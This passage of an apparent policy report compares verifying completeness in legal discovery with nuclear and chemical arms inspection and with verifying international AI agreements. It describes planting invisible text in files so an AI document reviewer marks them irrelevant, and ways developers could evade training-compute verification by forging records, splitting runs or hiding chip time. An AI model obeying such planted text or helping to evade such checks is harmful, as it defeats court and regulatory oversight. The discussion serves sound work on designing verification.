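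Proofs about training have also become faster. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a 512-token test on models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, plus roughly two minutes per billion parameters to commit to the model.

### Checking a classifier with less data

A different line of research examines whether someone can check a classifier with less data than it took to train. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff introduced this as PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021). An untrusted party proposes a classifier, and the verifier checks whether its error rate is within a small margin *ε* of the best that any classifier of the same type could achieve.

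The verifier can fairly easily estimate the proposed classifier's error rate by testing it on a random sample. Establishing that no other classifier would do much better is harder. For some types of classifier, the untrusted party can help by describing how the labeled data are distributed, because the verifier needs fewer examples to test such a description than to build one.

One type of classifier marks points on a line as positive if they fall within any of up to *d* intervals. Learning the best such classifier takes a number of examples proportional to *d*/*ε*². Mutreja and Shafer later designed a way to verify one using a number of examples that grows only with √*d*. With 10,000 intervals, that would be about 100 times fewer examples, ignoring constants. They also proved that verification generally needs at least about √*d*/*ε*² examples. But Goldwasser and colleagues found another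 type of classifier for which verification takes almost as much data as learning.

The verifier in this research draws its own random examples and knows their correct labels. A requesting party can't do this, because its opponent holds the documents and usually labels the sample. A neutral expert could draw and label the sample instead, and PAC verification might reduce the expert's work.

But PAC verification measures average error, so it would be a poor way to find a few hidden documents. Fifty documents are 0.005% of a collection of a million. With *ε* that small, 1/*ε*² is 400 million, which is 400 times the size of the collection.

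### An AI model as the neutral reader

A model could read the whole excluded set, which is too large for any human neutral to read. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* that a capable model could act as a trusted third party. The parties agree on a model, a prompt, and strict limits on inputs and outputs, and the model must retain nothing between uses. In their simplest example, two people want to know which of them is richer. Each enters a number, and the model can answer only "first" or "second".

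In a lawsuit, the producing party could load its whole committed collection, and the model could list by number any excluded documents that it classifies as responsive. A random sample of 1,500 would probably include none of 50 hidden documents. A model that identified 87.7% of responsive documents, as Relativity's aiR did in the opioid test, would flag about 44 of the 50. It could still miss all of them if they shared wording that caused it to misclassify them.

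The model would also raise many false alarms. In the opioid test, aiR wrongly selected about one in six non-responsive documents. At that rate it would flag about 150,000 of the 900,000 excluded documents, too many for a special master to read. A narrower question might work better because it would direct the check to the documents most likely to matter. Broadcom, for example, could have asked for any document suggesting that a Qualcomm employee took part in the Joint Video Team before September 2003.

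*NDAI Agreements* (2025) applies a similar idea to an inventor who wants to sell an invention but fears that an investor will steal it. AI agents negotiate for both inside secure hardware. As *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) explains, the hardware releases the agreement only if the agents reach a deal. *NDAI Agreements* calls this an "ironclad NDA" and finds that it can tolerate a broad range of agent errors. But the inventor has a reason to tell the agent everything, because the investor will pay more for an invention the agents can fully examine, while a producing party has no such reason to load a document that could lose it the case.

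### Who controls the reader

The requesting party would want a prompt broad enough to flag anything useful, and the producing party would want a narrow one. Judges already settle similar disputes over search terms, so they could probably settle these. The order of events matters more, because a producing party that knew the model and prompt before committing to its collection could run the model privately, see which documents it flagged and leave them out. The producing party should therefore commit before it learns either.

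The requesting party may also want to ask several questions, since it doesn't know what words its opponent's employees used. But each answer reveals a little about the documents, and 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish a million possibilities. Bamberger and colleagues warn that a series of checks can together reveal more than the parties intended. A judge could limit the number of questions and have a special master see the answers first.

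A producing party might manipulate the model by adding invisible text to a file, telling the model to mark it irrelevant. Running the model separately on each document would at least prevent one file from affecting the decision on another. Shumailov and colleagues note that anyone with a copy of an open model can experiment until they find text that misleads it. Yet they say that today's secure hardware is practical only with open models, because the parties need to inspect what is running. A company that altered an old email would be fabricating evidence, and a copy held by someone else could expose it. The company would take less risk by converting files to a format that the model reads badly, which would also be easier to explain as an accident.

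Secure hardware lets the parties check which program is reading the documents, as Duddu and He (2026) explain in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. A party sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip fingerprints the program it is running and signs the fingerprint and the number with a secret key built into the hardware. The party checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed program. The random number shows that the signature is new.

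Everyone must therefore trust the manufacturer. Duddu and He built what they describe as the first working system of this kind, but they did not try to protect it against side-channel attacks, in which an outsider infers secrets from signs such as how long a calculation takes. They also found that a model inside secure hardware can reveal private information in its answers, so they trained theirs to resist this and added a monitor that rewrites risky answers. A simpler safeguard would be to let the model return only document numbers.

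*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a test in which a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone trying to use them. The model marketplace OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which only sells access to AI models on secure hardware. Miller cautions that this is a small sample, and it doesn't show that the hardware itself failed. He also describes public logs that record which programs ran and when. A court could require such a log so an expert could later check what the model had run on.

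The same hardware could instead serve as the third party in the critical points protocol. The parties and the judge would then decide relevance, but the requesting party would again have to read some non-responsive documents.

Appeals would be easier for the producing party than for its opponent. If the model wrongly flagged a document, the producing party could ask a special master to read it, but if the model wrongly cleared the search, the requesting party would have no document to show the judge. The requesting party could ask for a second model to read the same committed collection, or first test the model on outside documents that both sides agree are responsive. But a judge who required it to identify a specific deficiency, as Judge Beeler did in *Schulte*, might refuse the second reading, because a verdict that nothing is missing doesn't identify one.

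## What arms-control inspection shows

A judge who requires the requesting party to point to a specific deficiency starts from the producing party's own account. Nuclear inspectors did much the same until 1991. They visited the sites a government had declared, checked what was there, and had little means of finding anything else. Then they learned that Iraq, where they had been inspecting declared sites twice a year, had a large secret uranium enrichment program.

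### Correctness and completeness

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and let it check the declaration. A declaration is correct if the material it lists exists in the stated amounts and places, and complete if the country has no other nuclear material.

Checking correctness is laborious but straightforward. Inspectors measure the material, compare the results with the operator's records, and leave seals and cameras so that nobody can move it unnoticed between visits. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) lists nearly 3,000 inspections and other on-site checks, more than 24,000 seals and nearly 1,400 cameras among the IAEA's totals for 2025.

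To check completeness, inspectors have to look for things that aren't in any record. According to an IAEA text in the Acronym Institute's archive, the agency's authority to do this comes from its agreements with individual countries. But the IAEA acknowledges that the system it had developed by the early 1990s had limited ability to do so.

Iraq had both undeclared sites and declared buildings where it lied about what happened inside. In discovery, a mailbox that nobody copied is like an undeclared site, while a damaging email in the excluded set is more like one of those declared buildings.

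### Iraq's growing declarations

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA inspected two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store at Iraq's Tuwaitha research center. Thorne (1992), who led one of the postwar inspections, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that these occupied not much more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated about secret work, but the IAEA had no hard information.

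After the war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything it could use to make a nuclear weapon, and authorized the IAEA to inspect suspected sites as well as declared ones. Iraq then admitted more each time the inspectors found something:

| Date in 1991 | What Iraq declared or admitted | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 18 | It had no material usable in a weapon | The Security Council had ordered a declaration |
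| April 27 | It had some material and facilities unknown to the IAEA | Inspections had not yet begun |
| July 7 | It had worked on three methods of enriching uranium and had nearly 400 tonnes of unreported uranium | Inspectors had photographed a convoy of enrichment equipment |
| October 14 | It had done research on nuclear weapons | Inspectors had seized a progress report on weapon design |
| October 21 | It had built the Al Atheer site partly for the weapons program | Weapons experts had repeatedly inspected suspect sites |

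The IAEA reported that year that the first inspection, in May, checked whether the April 27 declaration was accurate and complete. The inspectors soon located most of the nuclear fuel they already knew about, and Iraqi staff helped them measure it. Elsewhere at Tuwaitha, they found buildings stripped of equipment and signs of burned records. Someone appeared to have wrecked some buildings further after the wartime bombing. At Tarmiya, the inspectors noticed that the electricity supply was far too large for the transformer factory Iraq had described.

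Reconnaissance photographs then showed that immediately after the inspectors left, Iraqis had dug up disc-shaped objects near Tuwaitha and taken them away. The objects turned out to be magnets for separating uranium. When a second team traced them to a military camp, Iraq refused to let the inspectors in for three days, and by then the magnets were gone.

The team went to the next camp without warning. Officials held the inspectors at the gate, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving through a rear exit. Their colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment.

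Iraq's help with the fuel it had declared revealed nothing about what it had not declared. Similarly, Qualcomm's production of 1.2 million pages was no evidence that it had searched everywhere. Advance notice also matters. In Thorne's account, three days were enough to move tonnes of machinery, and a producing party usually has weeks or months to prepare before anyone checks its documents.

Even years of unusually intrusive inspection did not settle whether Iraq's declarations were complete. According to another IAEA text archived by the Acronym Institute, no key disarmament issues remained by December 1998. But the agency still lacked documents on weapon design, was unsure how much foreign help Iraq had received, and had no evidence that Iraq had given up its nuclear program for good. After the 2003 invasion, US investigators concluded that Iraq had ended the program in 1991. The IAEA was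 right to report its uncertainty, but anyone who took it as a sign of a hidden program was wrong. A requesting party could make the same mistake if its opponent can't prove that a search was complete.

### The Additional Protocol

The discoveries in Iraq led the IAEA to adopt the Additional Protocol in 1997, which countries can accept on top of their basic agreements. A country that accepts it must report on much more than nuclear material, including uranium mines, nuclear research, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and every building on a nuclear site. Under these rules, Iraq would have had to account for the unexplained three-quarters of Tuwaitha. Inspectors can also visit places with no declared nuclear material, usually at 24 hours' notice or less.

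Inspectors can take environmental samples at these places by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Uranium processing scatters microscopic particles that are very hard to remove completely, and a laboratory can identify them years later. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles this way at three undeclared locations in Iran that it visited in 2019 and 2020.

Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) states that until Iran applies it again, the agency cannot give "credible assurance" that the country has no undeclared nuclear material.

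The IAEA words its conclusions according to how much it has been able to check. In 2024, 137 countries had both a comprehensive agreement and the protocol. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful use, because it was still checking for undeclared material. In 2025, it drew the broader conclusion for 75 countries and was still evaluating 63, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

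Courts could easily adopt this distinction. A producing party would report recall for the documents it searched, and state separately what it had done to rule out other sources. A judge would then be less likely to assume that a recall of 85% covers mailboxes nobody searched.

### Managed access

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can enter sensitive places without seeing everything there. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection. It has to state its concern and the information behind it, but doesn't have to prove a violation. The inspected country may get as little as 12 hours' notice of the location. The international inspection team can't include nationals of either country, though the accuser can send an observer.

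The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the rules for "managed access". The inspected country may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit how many buildings the inspectors enter, or how much of a building's contents they examine, but the inspectors choose which ones. It may do this to protect national security, but not to hide a violation. If the country denies full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the item isn't part of a violation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look in from the doorway.

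Many of these rules have a rough counterpart in discovery:

| Rule for challenge inspections | Closest practice in discovery |
|---|---|
| Inspectors choose buildings or contents at random | A random sample of excluded documents |
| Chemical analysis shows only whether listed chemicals are present | A model that returns only the numbers of suspicious documents |
| Inspectors record vehicles leaving the site | An order to preserve documents, or a cryptographic commitment to the collection |
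| Inspectors keep no irrelevant material | Sampling in which the requesting party sees only responsive documents |
| The inspected country must offer other evidence about anything it covers | A privilege log, but usually nothing for documents excluded as non-responsive |

Random selection works much better for buildings than for documents. If a site has 20 buildings and inspectors enter five at random, they have a 25% chance of entering the one that contains a weapons workshop. A random sample of 1,500 from 900,000 excluded documents has only a 0.17% chance of including a particular email. Inspectors also see the buildings for themselves, whereas the Broiler Chicken order allows the producing party's own expert to label the sample.

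The rule in the last row of the table is the most useful one for courts to borrow. In *Schulte*, LinkedIn did not have to provide an elusion estimate because the subscribers had shown no specific deficiency. Under a rule like the convention's, LinkedIn could have kept its excluded documents private, but once the subscribers had explained their concern, it would have had to answer that concern in some other way, and the estimate would have been an obvious choice.

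Managed access would be too slow for computer files. The inspected country can take up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive to let them into the site. Someone must start recording outgoing vehicles within 12 hours, but those records wouldn't reveal that a file had been deleted. A court would need to secure a copy of the documents before the inspection.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in at least the first 25 years after it took effect in 1997, even though the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations. Rival governments accepted the inspection rules on paper, but this record does not show that inspectors working under them would catch a determined cheat.

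### Inspection quotas and satellites

New START, which expired in February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. Each country told the other where its missiles and bombers were and gave every one a unique identification number. Each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, including up to ten times at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design.

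Ten inspections a year could suffice because the inspectors were looking for large violations. Suppose a country had secretly added warheads to 10% of its missiles. If its rival checked ten missiles at random each year, it would have a 65% chance of finding at least one violation in the first year and an 88% chance within two. Cheating on a single missile would be much harder to detect but would hardly change the military balance, whereas hiding a single email might be enough to win a lawsuit.

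Each country also watched the other with its own satellites. The treaty prohibited interfering with them or hiding weapons from them. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston) explains that verification was easier because deployed weapons sit in silos, submarines and bombers, which are easy to count. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The satellites kept working because they did not need Russia's cooperation.

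A requesting party can't use satellites as arms inspectors do, but it can subpoena other companies and people who received its opponent's emails. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked for access because the images couldn't show what was inside. An email from a third party's server can be more informative than such an image because it contains the evidence itself. But the requesting party has to know whom to subpoena, and outsiders won't have a memo that circulated only within the opposing company.

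### Testing a warhead without learning its design

New START's inspectors did not need to prove that each covered object was a real nuclear weapon, because a country gained nothing by having its decoys counted as warheads. Under a treaty on dismantling warheads, however, a country could hand over fakes and keep the real weapons, so inspectors would have to test each object without learning how to build a warhead.

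Earlier designs for such a test put a computer between the detector and the inspector, who saw only a green or red light. The host might worry that the computer was recording secrets, and the inspector that the host had tampered with it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a test that never records the secret information, based on the zero-knowledge proofs that cryptographers use for digital data.

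They explain the idea with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the numbers match. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If the totals are equal, the bags almost certainly held the same number. Bob still doesn't know the number, because he never learned how many marbles were in the last two buckets beforehand. If Alice had rigged one pair, Bob would have had only a one in ten chance of leaving it unchecked.

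In computer simulations, the method detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium from a simplified weapon component. Glaser and colleagues developed the idea further in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), which also relied on calculations.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) built a working version with bubbles instead of marbles, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. A beam of neutrons passes through the object and forms bubbles in a row of detectors, with fewer bubbles where the object blocks more neutrons. Before the inspection, the host secretly adds to each detector the bubbles that a genuine warhead would keep from forming there. If a detector would collect 1,200 bubbles with nothing in the way but only 700 behind a genuine warhead, the host adds 500. After a genuine warhead is tested,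 every detector should contain about 1,200 bubbles, whatever the warhead's design.

The host could try to prepare detectors that match a fake. To prevent this, the inspector also tests a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps from a missile the inspector selected. The inspector randomly chooses which set of detectors to use on which object. If the host has prepared one set for the fake and one for the reference, there is a 50% chance the inspector will swap them. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

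Testing several objects at once makes cheating harder. Suppose a host presents nine fakes alongside the reference, and the measurement fails to notice 10% of mismatches. The host has a one in ten chance that the reference gets the right detectors, and otherwise a 10% chance that the measurement misses the problem. The total chance of escaping detection is at most

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%

and further rounds reduce it. A host who cheats also risks revealing secrets, because a mismatch leaves an uneven pattern of bubbles that depends on what is inside the objects. Dong and colleagues' critical points protocol deters lying in a similar way, since a party that mislabels documents may have to disclose more of them.

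Philippe and colleagues tested 2-inch cubes of aluminum and steel, not warheads. They hid the cubes under an aluminum hood and used seven detectors, one beam energy and one viewing angle. An object identical to the reference gave the expected flat result. The test clearly detected objects with the pattern reversed, a steel cube added, or a steel cube removed. It was less decisive when an aluminum cube replaced a steel one, because an identical object would produce a difference at least that large about 1.3% of the time. Philippe and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold or repeated tests for these cases.

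*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes a later experiment that compared the isotopes in two objects as well as their shapes. The method lets inspectors infer an upper limit on the amount of material, but the host can add enough extra material to make that limit useless.

All these methods test only objects that the host has declared and brought to the inspection. If a country declares ten warheads and hides an eleventh in a tunnel, the test will correctly pass the ten and miss the eleventh. The methods detect fakes, but requesting parties in discovery rarely suspect that the documents they received are fake and instead worry that others are missing.

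### When inspection reveals too much

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that many potential agreements fail because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would also endanger the inspected country. If a rival learns where the weapons are, it can check that there aren't too many, but it also knows where to attack. Their evidence comes from Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the two world wars, and the superpowers during the Cold War.

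Iran's dispute with the IAEA has the same features. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day. By November 2026, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had told the agency in February that normal inspections would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations".

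This makes a refusal hard to interpret. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that inspectors can presume a violation when a party won't cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. But the presumption is weaker if an honest party would also have a strong reason to refuse. Iran might be hiding a violation, hiding a plant from bombers, or both.

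Some of the evidence from discovery fits Coe and Vaynman's argument. A random sample with a good chance of including even one of 50 hidden documents would also include tens of thousands of irrelevant ones, and few companies would willingly show an opponent that many. Companies accept more inspection in merger reviews, where the agencies must keep what they see confidential.

Other cases fit less well. Dynamo gave the Internal Revenue Service more than 168,000 non-responsive documents under an agreed procedure. LinkedIn resisted giving its subscribers even an elusion estimate, and the danger of exposure can't explain much of this. A simpler explanation is that LinkedIn had little to gain from providing the figure and expected the court not to require it.

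A more basic difference is that a government can refuse to sign a treaty if it considers inspection too dangerous, while a company can't refuse to be sued. Unless the company settles, it has to produce documents whether or not the two sides agree on how to check the search. If a strong check would reveal too much, the search still goes ahead with a weak check or none.

A court can also reduce the danger by appointing a special master, who can read a company's excluded documents without passing them to its rival and can face punishment for leaking them. Governments find it harder to trust an international inspector this much, because a leaked location could lead to an air strike that no court could undo.

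### Where a lawsuit differs

Judges have far more power over a company than the IAEA has over a government. The agency's board found Iran in violation of its obligations in June 2025, but a year later the IAEA reported that its inspectors had recently been able to visit only one declared nuclear facility, the Bushehr power plant. A judge can order access, impose fines, bar evidence, or tell a jury to assume that missing documents were damaging. Tellermate lost its main defense because it had failed to preserve its sales records. But a judge has to learn that something is missing before using any of these powers.

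Documents are also easier to destroy than weapons equipment. Iraq tried to blow up some of its magnets, but the metal was too thick, whereas an employee can delete an email in seconds. But documents are also easier to copy, so a deleted email may survive with its recipients or in a backup that the employee has forgotten.

Inspectors can sometimes detect nuclear material that its owner has left out of every record. Uranium leaves particles on walls, enrichment magnets use enormous amounts of electricity, and a warhead blocks neutrons in a characteristic pattern. Inspectors can detect these signs without knowing what the owner intended. No instrument can detect that a document is responsive, because that depends on what its words mean in a particular dispute. A keyword search is the closest equivalent to wiping a wall for uranium, but it would have missed the documents in Blair and Maron's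 experiment that called an accident an "unfortunate situation".

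## Verifying AI agreements when the developer runs the system

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks, and only a few factories make those chips. Governments that agreed to limit such training could count the chips, much as inspectors count missiles. A rule that developers must report dangerous incidents would be harder to check because, much as in discovery, someone has to decide from the developer's own records which events count.

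### From documents to chips and incidents

| In discovery | Under a limit on training | Under a duty to report incidents |
|---|---|---|
| All the documents a party holds | All the AI chips a developer controls and everything they ran | All records of what the developer's models did |
| Responsive documents | Training runs above the limit | Events serious enough to report |
| The excluded set | Exempt chips, and jobs the developer describes as something else | Events the developer considers minor or outside the rule |

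Researchers who design checks on AI training usually compare them with other kinds of inspection. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) refers to nuclear inspectors and financial auditors. The parallel with discovery is an inference from how the two kinds of check work.

The parallel with document search is weakest for limits on training. A limit can be a number, such as a maximum quantity of computing, so nobody has to judge what a training run means. An inspector can also repeat part of a run and compare the results, whereas rereading an email only gives another opinion on its relevance. And an agreement can set record-keeping requirements before training starts, whereas a requesting party usually makes its request years after its opponent wrote the documents, as the Browns did when they wanted Tellermate's old sales records.

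Training is harder to police than document search in one respect: a developer could split a forbidden run into pieces that each look permissible, while each document is responsive or not on its own. Late detection is also less useful for training. A judge can bar a company's evidence after the fact, but Shavit notes that once someone has trained a forbidden model, others can copy it undetectably and run it on consumer hardware.

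The parallel with incidents is much closer, because a single event may be serious and the developer labels it. Suppose a developer considers 900,000 of the tasks its AI agents completed in a month uneventful, but 50 of them involved something it should have reported. A random sample of 1,500 of these tasks would have an 8% chance of including at least one of the 50, the same chance as with 50 hidden documents.

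### Inspecting chips at random

Shavit assumes that the developer would break the rule only if it could still appear to comply, and a producing party poses the same danger. The proposed system starts with each chip's firmware (its built-in control software), which pauses the chip at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights stored there. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts.) The developer keeps the copy, and the firmware saves a cryptographic fingerprint of it that the developer can't alter. The timing is random because a developer who could predict it could load fake weights just before each copy.

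Inspectors choose chips at random from a directory of chip owners. They check each chip's serial number, read its fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. For every fingerprint, the developer must produce a matching training transcript, which records the settings, the data in order, and intermediate versions of the model.

The number of inspections depends on how much of the developer's hardware a forbidden run would need. Let *q* be the chance that one randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run, and *p* the desired chance of catching it. Then

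*q* = (share of the chips used in the run) × (chance that a chip made a copy)

inspections needed = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*)

A developer with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need roughly 3,800 of them, or 3.8%, to complete a forbidden run of about 10^25 calculations in 30 days. If each chip makes a copy every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of making at least one during the run, so *q*, the share of all chips that would take part and make a copy, is about 3.6%. Inspecting 63 randomly chosen chips would give a 90% chance of catching the run. By comparison, a random sample of 63 from 900,000 excluded documents would have only a 0.35% chance of including any of 50 hidden ones.

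Smaller runs are much harder to catch. Shavit gives these figures for the same 100,000 chips:

| Size of the run, in calculations | Inspections a year for a 90% chance of detection within 30 days |
|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23, the size of GPT-3 | 24,300 |
| 2.6 × 10^24, the size of Google's PaLM | 2,980 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 |

A developer would gain little by spreading the run over more months, because it would use fewer chips at a time but face more inspections. The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit, since a copy made before the run reaches the limit is not evidence of a violation. Shavit estimates that the world would need about 232 inspectors to catch runs of 10^25 calculations anywhere among ten million faster chips, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

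These calculations leave out unmonitored chips. Shavit would exempt some chips for teaching and small experiments, because the same chips can run large-scale training or other work, such as climate models, and nobody can reliably tell the two apart. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the developer agreed to have monitored. The exemption resembles keyword culling in discovery, since anything the developer removes beforehand never enters the sample. By 2023 manufacturers had also sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features.

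In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest using human inspectors where verification technology isn't ready. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Governments could start doing this immediately, whereas most of the other methods they examine need years of research. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centers, because developers can increasingly train one model across several sites. Tracking is practical because few factories can make chips with small enough circuitry. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen in 2023.

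Inspectors can't tell what chips are running by counting them. Scher and Thiergart's most practical answer is to limit the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The outside connection would be fast enough to answer users' questions in text, but too slow for the chips to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart focus on the initial stage of training and accept that a future agreement may also have to cover later stages and everyday use.

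### Re-running a sample of the work

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100 chips for 30 days and says that none of the work broke the rules. An inspector could check this without taking away the developer's models or data:

1. The developer records every job, including its code, settings, data and the chips it used. During training, it also saves intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints.
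2. It commits to these records by giving the inspector their cryptographic fingerprints.
3. The inspector chooses some stretches of work at random, such as the training between two consecutive checkpoints.
4. The developer loads the records for those stretches into a small computing facility that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The facility checks the records against the fingerprints, repeats the work and compares the results.
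5. The inspector learns whether the results matched and whether the work complied with the rule, but never sees the underlying data.

If the month's work consisted of 10,000 equal stretches and the developer had falsified 5% of the records, a check of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one false record. The facility would need only 0.6% of the computing the developer used.

The comparison in the fourth step is the weak point. Two honest runs of the same training diverge because of small differences in how the hardware does arithmetic, so the facility has to accept results that are close but not identical. A dishonest developer can try to forge a record that falls within that tolerance. Shavit reports that researchers have already done this against earlier versions of the method. A government might spend more on the forgery than on the original training.

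Shavit suggests that the developer submit fingerprints of its data and settings before training starts. At that point the developer can't know what its chips will record at random moments during the run, so it is much harder to invent a training history that matches those records afterwards. This doesn't easily extend to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at tasks and so creates much of its data as it trains. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. But Shavit leaves a provably secure method as an open problem.

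A developer might also report one long training run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that an inspector can regenerate from a short number, so a half-trained model couldn't pass as a new one.

Even perfect records cover only the work that the developer reported. To find unreported work, the inspector can compare the reported jobs with the chips' total capacity, a method called compute accounting. The 10,000 chips provide 300,000 chip-days in a month. If verified jobs account for 92% of that, the remaining 24,000 chip-days would be enough for a secret training run of about 2 × 10^24 calculations, slightly fewer than PaLM's training used. A developer that saved its work and continued the run each month could reach 2.5 × 10^25 calculations in a year, so the inspector would have to add up the unaccounted chip-days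 across months.

Discovery has nothing like this, because the number of emails on a server doesn't indicate how many are responsive. A requesting party therefore can't calculate how many responsive emails are missing by subtracting the ones it received.

A developer could also evade compute accounting by overstating how long an ordinary job needed and using the extra time for something else. Baker and colleagues list estimating how efficiently a given job should run as an unsolved research problem.

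### What researchers have tested

The best measured results are for models answering prompts, not models in training. *DiFR* (2025) fixed the random numbers that a language model uses to choose its words, so that an honest second run would produce nearly the same text. Comparing 300 tokens from the two runs was enough to detect almost perfectly that someone had replaced the model with a compressed version. Ordinary hardware noise therefore doesn't have to defeat this kind of check, at least when the substitute differs from the original as much as that compressed version did.

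A cryptographic proof removes the need for a trusted facility but costs far more than re-running the answers. Razzaq (*Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, 2026) reports that FlashProve, Anthropic's proof system, can prove that answers came from Llama 4 Maverick, an open model. Pogorelec puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the original computation. If a developer had to prove one in every thousand answers, chosen at random, its computing costs would rise by roughly 7% to 9.5%. Re-running the same answers would add about 0.1%, plus the cost of the facility.

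FlashProve is better suited to AI agreements than to discovery because it keeps the model secret, which is what a developer most wants to protect. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules that slow AI development. But a proof that an answer came from a particular model doesn't show how that model was trained, or whether the developer is running another one elsewhere.

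The complete check is still only a design. Baker and colleagues say that researchers or governments still need to develop trusted facilities, tests for forged records and suitable monitoring devices. For training, inspectors could use the least technical parts soonest, such as counting chips and installing cameras.

### Work that nobody declared

Baker and colleagues divide verification much as the IAEA divides correctness from completeness. For declared work, inspectors must confirm that the developer produced its models and outputs as it described, and that these have the required properties. To rule out undeclared work, inspectors must account for how every known data center is used and confirm that there are no hidden ones.

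They propose six layers of verification, each meant to provide substantial evidence even if the others fail:

| Layer | What it would do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what each chip ran | Unsolved security problems; some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Compare data passing between chips with the declared job | The strongest versions need new hardware |
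| Sensors such as power meters | Check whether declared jobs add up to the total | Needs a trusted facility and tests for forged records |
| Whistleblower programs | Encourage staff to report violations | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Staff interviews | Reveal inconsistencies | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Find hidden sites and activity | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

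The proposal covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually verify rules on projects of this size, but they expect cheats could get around the first three layers until there is much more research and testing. The layers that rely on people need little new technology.

Discovery gives some reason to rely on witnesses. Broadcom learned of Qualcomm's hidden emails from a witness, and a secret training project would involve many more potential witnesses than a hidden email. But interviews failed in the same case because Qualcomm's employees misled the company's own lawyers. Inspectors would do better to check what staff say against physical evidence, such as a data center's monthly electricity use.

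### METR's assessment of Anthropic

No international agreement of this kind exists yet, but outsiders have begun to check some developers' claims. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

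METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate. The estimate is uncertain. An index of test scores gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Readers can't check all of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

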